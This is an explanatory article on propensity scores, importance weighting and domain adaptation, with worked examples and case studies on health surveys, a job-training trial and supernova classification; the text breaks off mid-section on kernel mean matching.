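# Propensity scoring and domain adaptation: reweighting or mapping data back to the i.i.d. setting

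## The i.i.d. assumption and two ways to restore it

Propensity scoring and domain adaptation are methods for using a predictive model on data that differ from its training data. Such differences are common. MIT's *Lecture Notes 15* (2024) gives the examples of hospitals that serve different patients, speakers who have different accents and financial markets that change over time. Propensity scores began in statistics as a tool for evaluating treatments without a randomised experiment, while domain adaptation developed in machine learning. Both are meant to restore the i.i.d. setting, in which the usual guarantees hold.

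Those guarantees rest on the i.i.d. assumption ("independent and identically distributed"): training and test examples come independently from one and the same distribution. Take a classifier and count how often it errs on $n$ such examples. Each example has the same chance of an error as any future example, so the average over the $n$ is an unbiased estimate of the future error rate. The estimate also tightens as $n$ grows. If $R_n(g)$ is the observed error rate of a classifier $g$ and $R_{\text{true}}(g)$ its long-run error rate, then, as the lecture notes *Learning Theory* derive from Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$

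$$|R_{\text{true}}(g)-R_n(g)|\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the two rates lie within 4.3 percentage points of each other, and with 100,000 examples within 0.43. (This holds for a classifier that doesn't depend on the examples. A model usually looks better on its own training data than it is, which is why people hold some data back for testing.)

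The formula contains no term for the data the model will be used on. If the distribution of those data differs from that of the training data, collecting more training data only brings the estimate closer to the wrong number. The textbook chapter *Generalization* says that without some assumption linking the two distributions, "we would be dead in the water".

The source is the distribution behind the labelled training data, and the target is the distribution on which the model will be used. For example, suppose the source is 80% young people and 20% old people, while the target is half and half. A fixed model that errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old has an error rate of $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times20\%=8\%$ on the source and $0.5\times5\%+0.5\times20\%=12.5\%$ on the target. With a million source examples and $\delta=0.05$ as before, the observed error rate would lie within 0.14 percentage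 points of 8%, far from the target error rate of 12.5%.

### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for the inputs (here, age) and $y$ for the output. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y),$$

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

- *Covariate shift*: $p(x)$ differs between source and target, but $p(y\mid x)$ is the same. The young/old case is one, provided that old people in the source resemble old people in the target.
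- *Label shift*: $p(y)$ differs, but $p(x\mid y)$ is the same. A mailbox gets more spam than before, and the spam looks the way it always did.
- *Changed relation*, or concept shift: $p(y\mid x)$ differs. A flat of a given size and age sells within a week in one city and sits empty for months in another.

These overlap slightly, because label shift usually changes $p(y\mid x)$ too. Suppose spam rises from 10% to 30% of all mail, and a model trained before the rise gives a message a 20% chance of being spam. MIT's correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Spam gets $0.2\times3=0.6$, ordinary mail gets $0.8\times0.7/0.9\approx0.62$, and the corrected chance of spam is 49%. The relation has changed a lot, but one number per class is enough to correct for it. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains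 that the weight for a training example likewise depends only on its output. When $p(y\mid x)$ changes without any such structure, unlabelled target data don't help, because inputs without outputs carry no information about the new relation.

### Weighting the source

Under covariate shift there is a clean repair. Give each source example the importance weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. For any model $f$ and loss $\ell$,

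$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]&=\sum_{x,y}\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\,p_S(x)\,p(y\mid x)\\&=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,p_T(x)\,p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(f(x),y)].\end{aligned}$$

The source probability cancels, so the weighted average over the source equals the plain average over the target. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with using this identity for covariate shift. In the running example, the young get weight $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and the old get $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted source error is $0.8\times0.625\times5\%+0.2\times2.5\times20\%=12.5\%$, which equals the target error.

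The same weights can be used in training, by minimising the weighted loss instead of the plain one. Whether this changes the model depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose the outcome is 10 for every young person and 20 for every old one, and the model can only predict a single number for everybody. Under squared loss, it predicts the average outcome, which is 12 on the source and 15 on the target. Weighted training on the source gives 15. A model that can predict a separate number for each age group learns 10 and 20 under any positive weights, so weighting makes no difference.

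*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) may offer a real example of this. The researchers trained a model on the financial literacy scores of Flemish pupils to predict the scores of pupils in Wallonia, where nobody had observed them. The weighted and unweighted versions performed about equally well. The Flemish and Walloon pupils may not have differed much, or the model, a sum of many decision trees, may have been flexible enough to need no weights. The researchers note that weighting offers no direct benefit for an individual prediction once the model has the right average outcome for each $x$. Without Walloon scores to check against, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

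### Getting the weights from a propensity score

The identity needs a ratio of two densities, and estimating densities with dozens of inputs is a miserable job. Fortunately one can skip it. Pool the source and target examples, forget the outputs, and ask for each example how likely it is to belong to the source given its inputs. That probability is the propensity score $e(x)$. If the pool contains equal numbers from source and target, Bayes' rule gives

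$$e(x)=\frac{p_S(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}=w(x).$$

An example's weight is the odds that it belongs to the target. Suppose we pool 1,000 people from the source (800 young, 200 old) with 1,000 from the target (500 of each). Of the 1,300 young people, 800 come from the source, so $e=800/1300=0.615$ and the odds are $500/800=0.625$. For the 700 old people, $e=200/700=0.286$ and the odds are $500/200=2.5$.

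When the numbers of source and target examples differ, the odds must be multiplied by the number of source examples divided by the number of target examples, as in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026). If the pool held 4,000 target people instead of 1,000, the odds for the young would be $2{,}000/800=2.5$, and multiplying by one quarter would give 0.625 again. Omitting this constant factor doesn't change which model is best in plain weighted training, but it does make an estimate of the error rate wrong unless one also divides by the sum of the weights.

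So the problem of estimating weights turns into an ordinary classification problem, and any classifier that outputs probabilities can attempt it.

The propensity score has a second use, and it's the older one. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, wanted to compare people who had received a treatment with people who hadn't, when nobody had assigned the treatment at random. In their setting $e(x)$ is the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded inputs. They proved that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of inputs:

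$$x\perp z\mid e(x),$$

where $z$ marks who got the treatment and $\perp$ means "is independent of". The reason is short. Given $x$, the chance of treatment is $e(x)$ by definition. Someone who already knows $e(x)$ therefore learns nothing more about $z$ from the rest of $x$, and since independence is symmetric, $z$ gives no further information about $x$ either. Forty recorded characteristics shrink to one number, and people who agree on that number are comparable as a group even if they differ on every one of the forty.

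Rosenbaum and Rubin needed one more condition, which they named strong ignorability, to estimate the treatment's effect by comparing similar people. Given the inputs, treatment assignment must be independent of how each person would fare with and without the treatment, and everyone must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. The difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people at a given score is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect at that score.

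Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, carried this over to prediction. Replace "received the treatment" with "belongs to the source". Under covariate shift, and with scores strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p_T(x,y\mid e(x))=p_S(x,y\mid e(x)).$$

Among examples with equal propensity score, source and target are back in the i.i.d. setting. The balancing result implies that their inputs have the same distribution at each score, and covariate shift implies that their outputs have the same distribution given the inputs. The joint distribution is the product of these two, so it is also the same. Prediction is easier here than estimating a treatment effect. A treatment can change a patient's outcome, so each patient has two possible outcomes to consider, while a person has only one because it doesn't depend on which dataset they are in.

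In the running example the only input is age, so "equal score" means "same age group" and the result looks trivial. If sex is also recorded, and each age group is half men in both the source and the target, then young men and young women share the score 0.615. Suppose the model errs on 2% of young women and 8% of young men. It then errs on 5% of the people with that score in both distributions, and we can tell that the two rates agree without looking at sex. We can therefore sort examples into groups of similar score and work within each group, without computing weights.

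### What weighting costs, and when it fails

Weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples do most of the work. The effective sample size says how much. If each example's loss has the same variance whatever its weight (a simplification), then the variance of the weighted average matches that of a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

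examples. When the weights average 1, this is $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. For the young and old, the mean squared weight is $0.8\times0.625^2+0.2\times2.5^2=1.5625$, so 1,000 weighted examples are worth 640 unweighted ones. That's a modest price for removing an error of 4.5 points. It climbs quickly, though. If the source were 99% young and 1% old, each old person would carry a weight of 50, and 1,000 examples would be worth about 40.

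A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which pulls them towards 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes how a smaller power lowers the variance, while a larger one corrects more of the difference between source and target. With $\lambda=1/2$ in the original 80/20 source, the young count for two thirds of the total weight and the old for one third. The effective sample size rises from 640 to 900, but the estimated error is 10% instead of 12.5%. This compromise might be worthwhile with thirty examples, but it clearly isn't with thousands, because the noise is already small and the bias remains.

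If the source contained no old people, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no examples to apply it to. Any weighting of the remaining examples would give the young people's error rate of 5%. The target error is 2.5% plus half the model's error rate on old people, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The target error could therefore be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, and the source data can't narrow that range.

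The condition that just failed is overlap, which requires every kind of input that occurs in the target to also occur in the source. The source can contain kinds of input that the target lacks, because those examples get weight zero and do no harm.

The weights can look normal even when the source and target don't overlap. For example, if the source included no one over 60, a smooth classifier would still return a propensity score for an 80-year-old in the target, and the weights on the source examples would all be finite. Capping the largest weights doesn't solve this problem. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) caps them but states that this steadies the estimate without guaranteeing overlap in the population. It is better to inspect the scores themselves, because target examples with scores near 0 have few or no counterparts in the source.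 Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues advise considering predictions only for the region where overlap is adequate.

Medical researchers face the problem when they apply a trial's results to patients in ordinary hospitals. In *Transporting*, Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) weighted 3,871 patients from a breast cancer trial to resemble 46,739 women in a national registry. The two groups differed so much in age and one tumour marker that the weights had limited ability to balance the other characteristics, and some weighted proportions didn't fall between the trial's figure and the registry's. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a 2026 framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, recommends assessing overlap and the other conditions before estimating anything.

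Weighting also needs ignorability, which means that once the recorded inputs are known, the output must not depend on whether a case belongs to the source or the target. For prediction, this is the unchanged $p(y\mid x)$ of covariate shift. Suppose the old people in the source were volunteers, fitter than most, and the model errs on 35% of the old in the target instead of 20%. The weights don't change, so the weighted estimate of the target error stays at 12.5%, but the true error is 20%. Overlap can be at least partly checked from the inputs, but ignorability involves the target's outputs, and no diagnostic can confirm it without some of them. People defend it by arguing that they have recorded everything that matters.

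### Mapping one dataset onto the other

Weighting leaves every example as it is and changes how much it counts. Domain adaptation in the narrower sense changes the inputs themselves.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same substance in the blood of similar patients with different instruments. At the source laboratory, readings average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a model flags anyone above 60. The target laboratory's instrument gives twice the source instrument's reading plus 10, so its readings average 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Without adjustment, the model would flag nearly everyone at the target laboratory.

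Weights are unsuitable here because the readings hardly overlap and $p(y\mid x)$ has changed too, since a reading of 65 is high on one instrument and very low on the other. Shifting and rescaling the target readings solves both problems. Subtracting 110 from each target reading, dividing by 20, multiplying by 10 and adding 50 turns a reading of 130 into 60, exactly what the source instrument would have shown, so the old threshold is right again. This map requires only the two averages and the two standard deviations, not target labels. MIT's notes call this situation covariate transformation, in which the inputs and the relation both change, but some transformation of the inputs undoes both changes.

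This mapping assumes that the two laboratories have similar patients. If the instruments are identical but the target's patients really have more of the substance, averaging 60 instead of 50, matching the averages wrongly subtracts 10 from every target reading. A patient at 65, whom the model should flag, drops to 55 and is missed. This is covariate shift, and the right correction is weighting, not mapping. We can't always tell from unlabelled readings alone whether a higher average comes from a different instrument or from different patients, so we need to know how the data were produced.

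Even when a map is appropriate, matching the distributions may not identify the correct one. If the readings are symmetric around their average, a map can reverse their order as well as rescale them, so that the highest target readings become the lowest. The reversed readings match the source just as well, but they put sick people where healthy people should be. Optimal transport, which pairs source and target points to keep the distances between them as small as possible, avoids the reversal in this example because it preserves the order of the readings. It succeeds when the true transformation is the one with the smallest distances, which is also an assumption about the world.

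For images or text, nobody can write the map down explicitly, so researchers train a neural network to find features $z=\phi(x)$ that follow the same distribution in source and target. They train a second network to classify examples as source or target from these features, and train the first to make that classification fail. Setting every feature to zero would achieve this but leave the features useless for prediction, so the training also rewards features from which a model can predict the source labels.

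A model built on such features carries over to the target if $p(y\mid z)$ is the same in both distributions. Covariate shift does not guarantee this in general, although MIT's notes treat it as a consequence. In the earlier example of the young and the old, suppose $y$ is an illness that 5% of the young and 20% of the old have. Features that drop age make source and target look identical, yet 8% of the source and 12.5% of the target are ill. No features can succeed here, because if $p(z)$ and $p(y\mid z)$ both matched, the overall proportion of ill people would match too. Mapping in this form therefore needs features that have the same distribution, and the same relationship to the output, in source and target. Such features can exist only if the outputs occur in the same proportions in both. (A theorem about domain adaptation bounds the target error when these conditions hold only approximately.)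 Weighting still works in the illness example.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) first learns a small set of features and then computes the weights from them. This has some appeal because, as Autenrieth and colleagues note, the variance of weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of inputs. The features must keep the input information that is relevant to the output, or the weights will correct the wrong thing.

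### The share of the gap recovered

To judge a correction one needs to know how bad things were without it and how good they could have been. Two models supply the ends of the scale. The source-only model learns from source data with no correction. The target-trained model learns from labelled target data, which is what the i.i.d. setting would have offered. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{\text{error of source-only model}-\text{error of adapted model}}{\text{error of source-only model}-\text{error of target-trained model}},$$

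with all three errors measured on the target.

Suppose the young have outcome 10 and the old 20, and a crude model predicts one number for everybody. Trained on the source, it predicts 12, and its mean squared error on the target is 34. Trained on the target, it predicts 15, with an error of 25. Training on the source with full weights also gives 15, which recovers 100% of the gap between the two errors. With the square roots of the weights, the model predicts 13.3, its error is 27.8, and it recovers 69% of the gap. A negative percentage means that the correction made the model worse than no correction, which researchers call negative transfer.

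The measure can exceed 100% when the target-trained model had few labelled examples, because an adapted model with plenty of source data can then outperform it. When the source-only model is nearly as good as the target-trained one, the denominator is tiny, so a little noise in the test results can swing the measure from strongly positive to negative.

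## Death rates carried from one US health survey to another by propensity scores

A proper test of weighting needs a target population whose outcomes are known but not used in the calculation. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) ran such a test on two US household surveys from around 1990. Death certificates show which participants in either survey later died. The source was the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults, and the target was the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738. The paper estimated the share of the target population that died within 15 years, using only the deaths in the source. The actual share was 27.67% in NHANES and 17.57% in NHIS, so using the NHANES figure as the estimate for NHIS gives an error of 10.10 percentage points.

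The two samples had very different demographics. People aged 75 or over made up 13.7% of NHANES but 6.8% of NHIS, and Black and Hispanic adults together made up 56% of NHANES but 20% of NHIS. Survey organisations usually publish weights that correct such imbalances. According to *Universal Adaptability* (Kern, 2022), a set of slides on the study, the researchers applied these weights to NHIS but not to NHANES, so the propensity score had to correct the imbalance from the data alone. This is a fairly easy test, because the sampling rates differed between demographic groups that both surveys recorded.

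### From survey membership to a death rate

The researchers used ten inputs: age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and body mass index. To get a propensity score from them, one fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a person in the pooled surveys belongs to NHANES:

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k)\big)}.$$

The fitting procedure picks the coefficients $b$ that make the observed memberships most likely. The odds of belonging to the target, $w=(1-e)/e$, then serve as weights for averaging the NHANES outcomes,

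$$\hat\mu_T=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if participant $i$ died within 15 years and 0 otherwise.

Using only age, in six groups, we can do the reweighting by hand from the figures Kim and colleagues report. People aged 75 or over get weight $6.75/13.69=0.49$, and people aged 25 to 44 get $43.61/36.43=1.20$. The weighted death rate is 20.6%, so age alone removes about seven of the ten points of error.

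Weighting by ethnicity alone makes the estimate worse, raising the death rate to 33.1% and the error from 10.1 points to 15.5. White participants get weight $75.81/42.56=1.78$, and 37% of the White participants in NHANES died, compared with 19% in NHIS, presumably because those in NHANES were much older. Correcting one difference between two samples can thus move an estimate away from the truth if another difference is correlated with it.

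With all ten inputs, propensity weighting gave an error of 2.37 percentage points. Weighting recovered 77% of the gap if we treat the true NHIS rate as the target-trained benchmark, with zero error. The table gives the main methods' errors in percentage points, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Group | True rate (%) | No correction | Weighting | Separate score for the group | Weights and forest | Forest alone | Multicalibrated forest |
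|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | +10.10 | +2.37 | – | +0.35 | +1.11 | +0.52 |
| Men | 18.77 | +11.80 | +2.51 | +0.91 | −1.34 | −0.34 | +0.11 |
| Women | 16.48 | +8.63 | +2.40 | +3.99 | +1.89 | +2.43 | +0.90 |
| White | 18.70 | +18.55 | +3.53 | +0.75 | +0.19 | +1.03 | +0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | +4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.23 | +1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | +5.18 | +6.03 | +1.76 |

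For Black adults, weighting turned an estimate that was 4.14 points too high into one that was 4.00 points too low. For White adults, it left the estimate 3.53 points too high. A logistic regression without interaction terms would produce this pattern, because it multiplies a factor for age by a factor for ethnicity and so corrects for age equally strongly in every ethnic group. But age seems to have differed between the surveys much more among White participants than among Black participants, so an average correction is too weak for White participants and too strong for Black participants. Using a separate propensity score for each group shrank both errors below one point, although it made the error for women larger.

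### Adding a model of the outcome

Statisticians can also estimate the target death rate without weights, by a method they call imputation. They train a model on the source to predict death from the inputs, apply it to every person in the target and average the predictions. Under covariate shift, this works if the model is correct. The random forest had an error of 1.11 points, which fell to 0.35 when Kim and colleagues trained it on propensity-weighted examples.

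The theory behind such combinations is double robustness. Let $m(x)$ be the outcome model's prediction and $\hat w(x)$ the estimated weight. The standard combined estimate takes the average prediction over the target and adds the weighted average of the model's mistakes on the source:

$$\hat\mu_T=\mathbb{E}_T[m(x)]+\mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat w(x)\,(y-m(x))\big].$$

If $w(x)$ is the true weight and $\mu(x)$ the true average outcome at $x$, then under covariate shift and overlap the error of this estimate is

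$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w(x)-w(x))\,(\mu(x)-m(x))\big].$$

The two errors are multiplied, so their product is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right. When both are slightly wrong, the product is usually smaller than either error.

In the earlier example, 5% of the young and 20% of the old have an illness, the source is 80% young, and the target is half young and half old. A bad outcome model predicts 8% for everybody, so its average over the target is 8%, but the true rate is 12.5%. With the correct weights, the correction is $0.5\times(5-8)+0.5\times(20-8)=4.5$ points, which brings the estimate to 12.5%. If the outcome model were right, its errors would average zero in each age group, so wrong weights would do no harm. If both the model and the weights are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be right. With the bad model and equal weights, for example, it stays at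 8%.

The forest of Kim and colleagues doesn't quite have this property, because they used the weights to train it and did not add the correction term. For a linear regression with an intercept, weighted training makes the weighted mistakes average zero, so the correction term would add nothing. With a forest, the weighted mistakes may not average zero on new data. The figure of 0.35 is also partly due to luck, because the estimate was 1.34 points too low for men and 1.89 too high for women, and these errors nearly cancelled in the total.

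Among people aged 18 to 24, the ranking of the methods reversed. Weighting was almost exactly right, while the forest on its own put their death rate at 8.3% instead of 2.2%. In NHANES, the survey used to train the forest, only 3.8% of this age group died, so the forest probably overestimated their risk there too, perhaps because its trees grouped some of them with older people.

### One predictor for many targets

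A fault of that kind is visible in the source, so one can repair it there without knowing anything about the target. This is the idea behind multicalibration, which computer scientists developed to stop predictors from being systematically wrong about minority groups. Take a collection $C$ of functions $c(x)$, each of which picks out a group or weights people in some other way. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated on the source, up to a tolerance $\alpha$, if

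$$\big|\mathbb{E}_S[c(x)\,(y-p(x))]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }c\text{ in }C.$$

If $c$ is 1 for people aged 18 to 24 and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how far the average prediction for that age group can be from its death rate. (Kim and colleagues use this weaker version, also known as multiaccuracy. The stronger version applies the same requirement separately to people who received similar predictions.)

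The algorithm, MCBoost, can start from any predictor, here the random forest. It fits a simple regression to the predictor's mistakes on labelled source data. If the regression finds a pattern larger than the tolerance, MCBoost adjusts the predictions to reduce it, then repeats the search. It stops when the regression finds no such pattern.

The connection with propensity scores comes from choosing $C$ to contain importance weights. Under covariate shift and overlap,

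$$\mathbb{E}_T[p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_T[y]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,(p(x)-y)\big].$$

The left side is the error from averaging the predictions over the target. If $w$ belongs to $C$, the right side is at most $\alpha$ in size, by the definition of multicalibration. If the closest weights in $C$ instead differ from $w$ by $\Delta$ on average, the error is at most $\alpha + \Delta$ in size, because a predicted probability and an outcome of 0 or 1 never differ by more than 1.

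Kim and colleagues' theorem compares multicalibrated predictions with propensity weighting. It takes a class of propensity models, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded inputs, and assumes that $C$ contains the odds from every model in the class. For any target, the error from averaging the multicalibrated predictions is then at most $\alpha+\Delta$ larger than the error from weighting with the best-fitting model in the class. They call this property universal adaptability.

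With a multicalibrated predictor, nobody has to fit a new propensity model for each target. A research organisation can train one predictor on its own labelled data and publish it, and a hospital elsewhere only has to apply it to its patients' inputs and average the predictions. In the mortality test, the multicalibrated forest had an overall error of 0.52 points without using any NHIS data in training. It improved on the plain forest in eleven of the twelve groups examined, the exception being people aged 75 or over. For the youngest adults, it estimated a death rate of 4.0% when the target rate was 2.2%, which was slightly worse than using the source rate of 3.8% without correction.

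The guarantee covers averages. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that accurate individual predictions in the target population are harder to achieve and need a richer collection of functions, which also depend on the prediction. *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends the approach to treatment effects in populations that are unknown in advance.

In principle, multicalibration involves no trade-off with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues write, since perfect predictions satisfy every condition. With limited data, however, there can be one. Ye and Li (2026) simulated the procedure in *Multicalibration Boosting* and found that more groups and finer divisions improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error. Stopping the algorithm early helped limit this increase.

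### A stronger shift, and trimming

The health surveys differed by a fixed amount. To see what happens as the difference grows, Kim and colleagues turned to data from the Pew Research Center on whether people had voted in the 2014 midterm election. The source was 31,319 online interviews with people who had volunteered for them, and the reference was 20,000 observations from high-quality surveys. The researchers estimated a propensity score $\sigma(x)$ between the two from age, sex, education, ethnicity and region, then built artificial targets by raising its odds to a power $q$:

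$$\frac{e_q(x)}{1-e_q(x)}=\left(\frac{\sigma(x)}{1-\sigma(x)}\right)^q.$$

As $q$ increases, a few people with low scores soon dominate the average. Someone with a score of 0.2 has weight 4 at $q=1$, 16 at $q=2$ and 64 at $q=3$, while someone with a score of 0.8 has weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64.

The error of the uncorrected source average grew in proportion to $q$. Propensity weighting stayed nearly unbiased even under extreme shift, but its estimates varied widely from sample to sample. The artificial selection depended only on recorded inputs, so ignorability held by construction, and the low bias is a best case.

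Trimming limits the damage from extreme scores, either by capping the scores so that no weight exceeds some maximum or by dropping people with extreme scores. In the earlier example of a source that is 99% young, capping the weight of old people at 10 instead of 50 raises the effective sample size of 1,000 examples from about 40 to about 290. However, old people then make up only a sixth of the total weight instead of half, and the estimated error rate is 7.5%, while the true rate is 12.5%. Kim and colleagues also found that trimmed weights gave much steadier estimates in the voting data, but the estimates were further off at extreme shifts.

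When a logistic formula generated the shift, the forest trained on weighted examples remained considerably biased, although weighting alone was nearly unbiased. This suggests that the weighted forest isn't fully doubly robust. How well multicalibration did depended on the collection $C$. When MCBoost searched for mistakes with a linear regression, its errors were low overall, competitive with those of weighting and less noisy. When it searched with decision trees, it did well on shifts that a tree had generated but poorly on logistic ones. We should expect this from the theorem, because $\Delta$ is large when no function in $C$ resembles the true weights. An analyst who publishes a predictor for unknown targets therefore still has to guess what the shifts will look like.

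### The job-training trial

Sampling plans strongly influenced who ended up in NHANES. Selection into a job-training programme is harder to model because it depends on people's circumstances and motivation, which surveys record only in part. The best-known test of propensity scores comes from such a programme.

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave work experience to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and people who had been addicted to drugs. Its operators chose participants at random from eligible applicants, so comparing trainees with rejected applicants gives an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect on earnings. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the rejected applicants with men from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), and found that the statistical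 methods of the day mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result. The trial showed a gain of \$886 a year for men, while his regression with the most controls gave a loss of \$805 with the CPS and \$1,228 with the PSID.

Here the survey men are the source and the trainees are the target. The surveys show what men earned without the training, and the task is to use them to estimate what the trainees would have earned without it. Men in the trial had earned far less in 1975, about \$3,000 compared with \$14,000 in the CPS and \$19,000 in the PSID.

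Dehejia and Wahba (1999) reanalyzed the data using propensity scores in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known, which left 185 trainees and raised the trial's estimate to \$1,794. Next, they estimated each man's probability of being a trainee and discarded survey men whose scores were below the lowest trainee's. This removed 12,611 of the roughly 16,000 CPS men and 1,333 of the 2,490 PSID men. They compared trainees' earnings with those of the remaining survey men, either within groups with similar scores or by matching each trainee to the survey man with the nearest score.

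| Comparison men | Plain difference | Grouping by score | Matching by score | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | −\$8,498 | \$1,713 | \$1,582 | \$1,794 |
| PSID | −\$15,205 | \$1,608 | \$1,691 | \$1,794 |

These recoveries are remarkable, but they relied on few comparable people. In the PSID analysis, more than half of the trainees had propensity scores above 0.8, but only seven PSID men did. When Dehejia and Wahba also adjusted for the inputs within groups, the standard errors were \$1,152 for the CPS and \$1,581 for the PSID, so agreement to within \$200 was partly luck. The results also depended on including 1974 earnings among the inputs. Without them, the PSID estimate from grouping fell to −\$869, while the CPS estimate was still \$1,234.

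Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does matching overcome LaLonde's critique of nonexperimental estimators?*, were less impressed. The estimates changed greatly with the choice of inputs and sample, as they explain in the working-paper version. Matching worked most reliably when they compared changes in earnings over time instead of levels. This cancels differences between the groups that stay constant over time, such as those from living in different regions or answering different questionnaires.

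Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with ten estimators, including modern doubly robust ones. They also trimmed the data to improve overlap, dropping trainees with no comparable survey men and survey men with no comparable trainees. With the CPS, the trimmed estimates all centred on the trial's figure for the same trainees, \$1,911. With the PSID, trimming also brought the estimates closer together, but all were negative while the trial showed a gain of \$306, although the standard errors were too large to rule out chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, the trimmed estimates again agreed with one another but were mostly negative, so agreement after trimming did not mean the estimates were right.

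Imbens and Xu checked for violations of ignorability with a placebo test. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. The trial data gave roughly zero, but every estimator that used survey men gave a large loss, with or without trimming. The test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the inputs, so its failure could mean that those earnings are needed to make the groups comparable, in which case the main analysis, which includes them, would be sound. It could equally mean that the trainees differed in something nobody recorded. Either way, the close match with the CPS is weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere, and Imbens and Xu say that combination of data appears to be an outlier. They also reanalysed a study of Massachusetts lottery players, which passed its placebo tests. That study had six years of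 earnings from before the win, which probably captured most of the differences between winners of large and small prizes.

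## Classifying supernovae from an unrepresentative training set

The previous tests estimated averages over a population, such as a death rate. Astronomers classifying exploding stars by type need a prediction for each star, and their labelled examples are also unrepresentative. Autenrieth and colleagues used this problem to compare importance weighting with their method, StratLearn, which groups examples by propensity score and trains a separate model on each group.

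Astronomers want to find Type Ia supernovae. These explosions all have nearly the same true brightness, so astronomers can work out their distances from how bright they look and use those distances to measure the expansion of the universe. A spectrum identifies a supernova's type but requires a lot of telescope time, so astronomers take one for only a few supernovae, mostly bright and blue ones. For the others they have only a light curve, a series of brightness measurements over time through different colour filters.

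The data came from a simulation for a public classification challenge, so the true type of every supernova is known and can be used to check predictions. The source contains 1,102 labeled supernovae, and the target contains 20,216 unlabeled ones. Each supernova has 102 inputs: its redshift (a measure of distance), its brightness, and 100 numbers that are similar for supernovae with similar light curves.

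Type Ia makes up 51% of the source but only 23% of the target. This is better described as covariate shift than label shift, since the selection favours bright and blue supernovae and the inputs contain information about both properties. Label shift would require supernovae of a given type to have the same distribution of inputs in both sets, but those in the source tend to be brighter.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen Type Ia supernova gets a higher score from the classifier than a randomly chosen supernova of another type. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the target-trained benchmark, they trained on 1,102 random target supernovae and tested on the remaining 19,114. All the classifiers were random forests.

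| Training data | AUC on the target | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Source, no correction | 0.902 | 0% |
| Source, best importance weights | 0.924 | 31% |
| Source, in strata (StratLearn) | 0.958 | 80% |
| Random sample of the target | 0.972 | 100% |

### Estimating the weights

Importance weights can be computed by estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing the target density by the source density, but this is unreliable with 102 inputs. A kernel density estimate, for instance, is the sum of small bumps, one centered on each example. With 102 inputs, most of the space is far from any bump, so the estimated source density there is near zero, and dividing by it turns small errors into enormous ones.

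The source-versus-target classifier from the first section needs no densities. For source inputs $x_i$ and target inputs $x'_j$, it chooses the propensity score $e(x)$ that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\log e(x_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\log\big(1-e(x'_j)\big),$$

and the odds then give the weights.

Other methods fit the weights directly. Kernel mean matching starts from a kernel $K(x,x')$, a function that measures how similar two examples are. It looks for non-negative weights $w_i$ that minimise

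$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_i w_i\,K(\cdot,x_i)-\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_j K(\cdot,x'_j)\Big\|^2 .$$

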